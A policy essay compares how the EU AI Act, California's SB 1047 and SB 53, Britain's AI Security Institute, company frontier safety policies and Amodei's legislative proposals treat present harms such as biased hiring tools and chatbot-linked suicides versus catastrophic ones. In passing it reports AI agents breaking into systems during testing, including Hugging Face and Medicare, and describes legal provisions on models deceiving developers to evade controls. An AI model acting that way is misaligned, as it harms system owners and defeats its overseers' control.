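Most lawmakers base rules on either how people use a system or how powerful it is, and they seldom try to settle what "safety" means. Rules about use deal mostly with present harms. For example, one might set standards for any software that sorts job applicants. Rules about power deal mostly with hypothetical harms. They give duties only to the makers of the largest models, usually because those models might one day cause a disaster. Some harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, don't fit either category very well.

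### Europe's two timetables

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for both kinds of harm. One part covers high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit checks, education, policing and medical devices. Companies that sell systems for these uses must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the training data for bias, keep records, and make sure a person can oversee the system.

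Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Makers of the most powerful ones have extra duties because of "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm that could spread widely and affect public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The maker must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 must always consider four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

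These two parts of the Act now have different timetables. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules for hiring, credit and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as National Law Review notes. But an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys will apply from August 2028.

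The Commission can already fine a company that fails to assess whether its new model might escape control, but nobody can use the high-risk rules against a biased hiring tool for another year. People who put present harms first would have wanted enforcement to start in the opposite order.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the delay would allow time to finish the technical standards companies need to comply. She denied that the EU was backing down, TRT World reported in *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The standards were late. But Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites two campaign groups' finding that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. This is evidence of who had access, but not that the access caused the delay.

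The postponement may also have a permanent effect, because the high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market unless its maker significantly changes the design. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. The test applies to each type and model, so a company that starts selling a tool in November 2027 can apparently keep selling the same version for years, while a rival that launches an identical tool in January 2028 would have to comply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies a reason to rush their riskiest products to market. Older discrimination and data protection laws still apply to these tools, but a rejected applicant usually has to notice the problem and complain.

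The amendment also strengthened protection against one present harm. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have been in force since 2 December 2026.

### California's vetoed bill and its successors

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which was aimed at models more powerful than almost any then on sale. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their makers would have had to guard against "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that the makers would also have had to be able to switch off any model they controlled.

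California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. This is an argument for regulating how models are used. Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous month, several of them about fake images and voices. Such rules work well for a hiring tool or a system that controls a water supply, but they can't do much about a model that causes damage before anyone has put it to use, as OpenAI's agents did during testing in 2026.

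A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. They must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk and report the worst incidents to the state, but the law doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

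SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause a "single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the incidents covered as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes such as cyberattacks that a model commits autonomously, and a model evading its developer's or user's control. The law firm Goodwin (2025) contrasts these risks with more immediate ones that the law does not cover, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

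The words "single incident" exclude harms spread across many separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each in a different home, the toll would be higher than 50, but no single incident would come near the threshold. An autonomous cyberattack on a hospital that seriously injured 51 people would cross it. The same words exclude most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

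Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute includes a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have gone further by giving companies 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request.

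California has dealt with present harms in separate laws. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* reports that Governor Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026. One of them, the "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone solely on the basis of an automated decision. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no such ban in any other state. An employer that relies mainly on software must have a person corroborate the result and must describe the data behind it on request. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that business groups thought the definitions too vague to follow. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the act.

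The No Robo Bosses Act protects people who already have jobs. The main protection for applicants is a set of state regulations, in force since October 2025, which confirm that laws against discrimination apply to automated hiring tools.

Adam's Law, another of the 2026 laws, covers companion chatbots. The companies that run them must have a plan for conversations about suicide, assess the risks to children every year, submit to independent child safety audits, and tell parents when a child turns off safety settings, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The law amends a 2025 law that already required these companies to have a protocol for suicidal users of any age. Most of the new duties concern children, so adults gain much less.

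Not all of California's laws fit this division neatly. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) includes a law that requires companies selling synthetic genetic material to verify their customers and check their orders. That law could help prevent an engineered pandemic, which is among the most severe hypothetical harms, but it applies regardless of any AI model's size or use and would work equally well against a terrorist who had learned biology from textbooks.

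### Summits and institutes

The British government focused the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on the most advanced models and the dangers of misuse and loss of control. It acknowledged that bias, misinformation and lost jobs were serious but left them to other international bodies and national governments. The declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU was broader, mentioning fairness, bias and privacy as well as "catastrophic" harm.

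In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm. Meredith Whittaker had used the word in the same way in her reply to Hinton.

President Biden had signed an executive order two days earlier that covered both kinds of harm. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to give the government their safety test results, and federal agencies had to write guidance on discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and replaced it three days later with one meant to remove obstacles to the industry. The Information reports that he later accused Biden of trying to "paralyze" AI companies by emphasizing safety. In Paris that February, Vice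 President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The revocation helped neither side of the dispute, since it ended both the reporting duty for powerful models and the instructions on discrimination. By late 2026, growing fear of new models had disrupted the administration's plans, but the administration's main response was a voluntary accord that company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September.

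Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but would study serious risks such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological weapons. But the government also gave the institute a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have many victims.

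The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, changed similarly in its 2026 edition, which dropped bias and privacy but kept fraud and sexual images made without consent. In both cases, officials or experts separated dangerous acts from unjust decisions more than present harms from future ones. They kept the present harms that involve crime and left out unfair treatment by employers, banks and governments.

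### Thresholds in company policies

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies defining when a model's risks would become intolerable. Most of these frontier safety policies work roughly the same way. The company picks a few dangerous abilities, tests each new model for them, and adds safeguards if the model reaches a set level.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of these needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them even during development.

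Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used almost the same numbers to describe catastrophe. A revision in February 2026 relied less on fixed commitments and more on regular risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed. Google DeepMind's policy is similar, though in September 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

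OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. An attack that killed 200 people and did $2 billion in damage would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This difference matters less than it might seem because OpenAI acts on what a model can do, before any harm occurs, and a model that could help kill thousands could also help kill 200. Still, an ability that could only cause medium-sized disasters might never reach OpenAI's threshold.

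Bias, harmful advice to one person and lost jobs all fall below these levels. Companies deal with some of them in other documents. Usage policies list what customers may not do, and OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how a model should behave, including towards someone in distress. OpenAI already tested how its models responded to users at risk of suicide. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release.

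OpenAI's policies treat the two kinds of harm differently after a bad test result. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should not release a model that reaches the "High" level without adequate safeguards. It has published no comparable level of bias or bad advice at which it would have to hold a model back. That is partly because such harms are matters of degree, and partly because every model has some bias, so a company that promised never to release a biased model could not release any. But it would be fairly easy to set a maximum rate of dangerous replies to suicidal users in a fixed test.

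SB 53 gives these policies some legal force, since a large developer must publish a plan for catastrophic risk and can be fined up to $1 million for a breach. It gives no such force to a company's promises about bias or distressed users. Even the plans for catastrophic risk may not be the ones that matter most inside the company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its scaling policy alongside it.

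### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger rules about power on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and set out five principles for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally.
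- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a still more advanced one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. He said Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

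None of the five principles is about hiring software or companion chatbots. Amodei would leave the harms these cause mostly to liability and state law. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

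David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies were asking for rules that they could afford but smaller rivals couldn't. This was nearly the reverse of what Timnit Gebru had meant in October, when she used the phrase for companies that lobby to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which are easy to bear for a laboratory with one family of models but not for businesses with many small custom ones.

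This is a fair worry about a badly written law. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would address much of it, because a start-up with revenue of $5 million would be exempt. The exemption would have a drawback, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen point out. Amodei had answered similar criticism in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down companies like itself (Fortune, 2026).

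Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic meant it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports his complaint that the company had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Comparing what a company says with what it lobbies for provides better evidence than guessing at its motives. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, feared another kind of capture, in which regulators approve a model even though they can't tell whether it is dangerous.

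WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several proposals from the summer and early autumn, most of them about powerful models. The Frontier Act, for example, would require audits of large developers and let the commerce secretary restrict work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Congress has passed none of these proposals. VandeHei and Allen noted on 2 December that 11 weeks of appeals from the companies' leaders had produced no new laws.

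### Three harms under each instrument

The table shows roughly how each law or policy would treat a biased hiring tool, a chatbot linked to a suicide, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Some entries are guesses about how officials or courts would read untested definitions.

| Instrument | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot linked to a suicide | Break-in by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Covered, unless already on the market and not significantly changed | Usually not high-risk | Usually not high-risk |
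| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Rarely | May be a reportable incident | May be reportable; unclear if the model was still in testing |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Guidance on discrimination | No specific rule | Companies shared test results, but had no duty to report incidents |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No | Probably reportable within 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | Probably not | Right kind of event, too little damage; reportable if the model's deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe |
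| California's rules on present uses | Covered by discrimination law | Crisis plan for all users; audits to protect children | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold; other policies apply | Hacking ability is tracked, but the damage was far below "severe harm" |
| Amodei's proposals (not law) | Left to states and courts | Left to states and courts | A main target |

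The laws cover the break-in least well of the three, even though people who fear catastrophe want to hear about this kind of event most. It injured nobody and did too little damage to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophe. The rules on employment and companion chatbots don't apply to it. The European rules exempt research and testing before a model goes on the market, which might exclude a break-in by an unreleased model. Criminal laws against hacking usually require that a person meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI did.

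Reporting might not have helped the victims either. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in at least 29 days after documenting it. SB 53, if it applied, would have required a report within 15 days, but to an office in California. A better rule would require companies to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, regardless of the damage. This would help the owner and people looking for early signs of loss of control.

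The law more clearly covers a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot if the user was a child in California. Cases involving adults are left mostly to the courts, where a family has to show what the chatbot contributed to the death. The EU has banned manipulative techniques that cause significant harm since February 2025, but merely agreeing with a desperate person may not count as manipulation.

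On paper, the law covers the biased hiring tool best, because laws against discrimination are much older than machine learning. The main problem is that rejected applicants rarely know what the software did. The European rules for high-risk systems were supposed to fix this by making companies check for bias in advance, but the EU postponed them.

### Whether one kind has crowded out the other

In Europe, rules about catastrophe went ahead while rules about discrimination were delayed, but there is little sign that one caused the other. The Commission said it delayed the rules because standards were late, and critics blamed business lobbying. Neither explanation involves fear of extinction. The first draft of the Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared, and kept the high-risk rules.

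In 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks and signed many on present harms. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, and two weeks later the state's first law on companion chatbots. In September 2026, with Jacob Coxon's warning in the news, he approved nearly all of the major privacy and AI bills on his desk. This is evidence against the strong claim that alarm about the future makes politicians lose interest in everything else. Alarm could still affect which bills lawmakers write, but the legislature had passed the 2026 bills by 31 August, before Coxon resigned, so any such effect would only show up in 2027.

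Britain's institute is the clearest example of a public body stopping work on a present harm to concentrate on severe ones. But the government presented the change as a matter of national security and crime, and the institute took on more work on fraud and child abuse at the same time.

Attention to one kind of harm seems most likely to crowd out the other in Congress, because it passes so few laws about AI. In 2025 it passed one about a present harm, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. Since then, its members have proposed far more laws about each kind of harm than they have enacted.

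A federal law could still force a trade-off between the two kinds of harm through pre-emption, in which Congress stops states from making their own rules on a subject. The October draft that Anthropic supported would have pre-empted some state laws. Mowshowitz, who fears catastrophe, opposes pre-empting state rules on the most advanced models but is open to it for deepfakes, content labels and child safety. If Congress passed a law on those terms, people who fear catastrophe would get a national law, but families in California might lose Adam's Law. Amodei says he wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.
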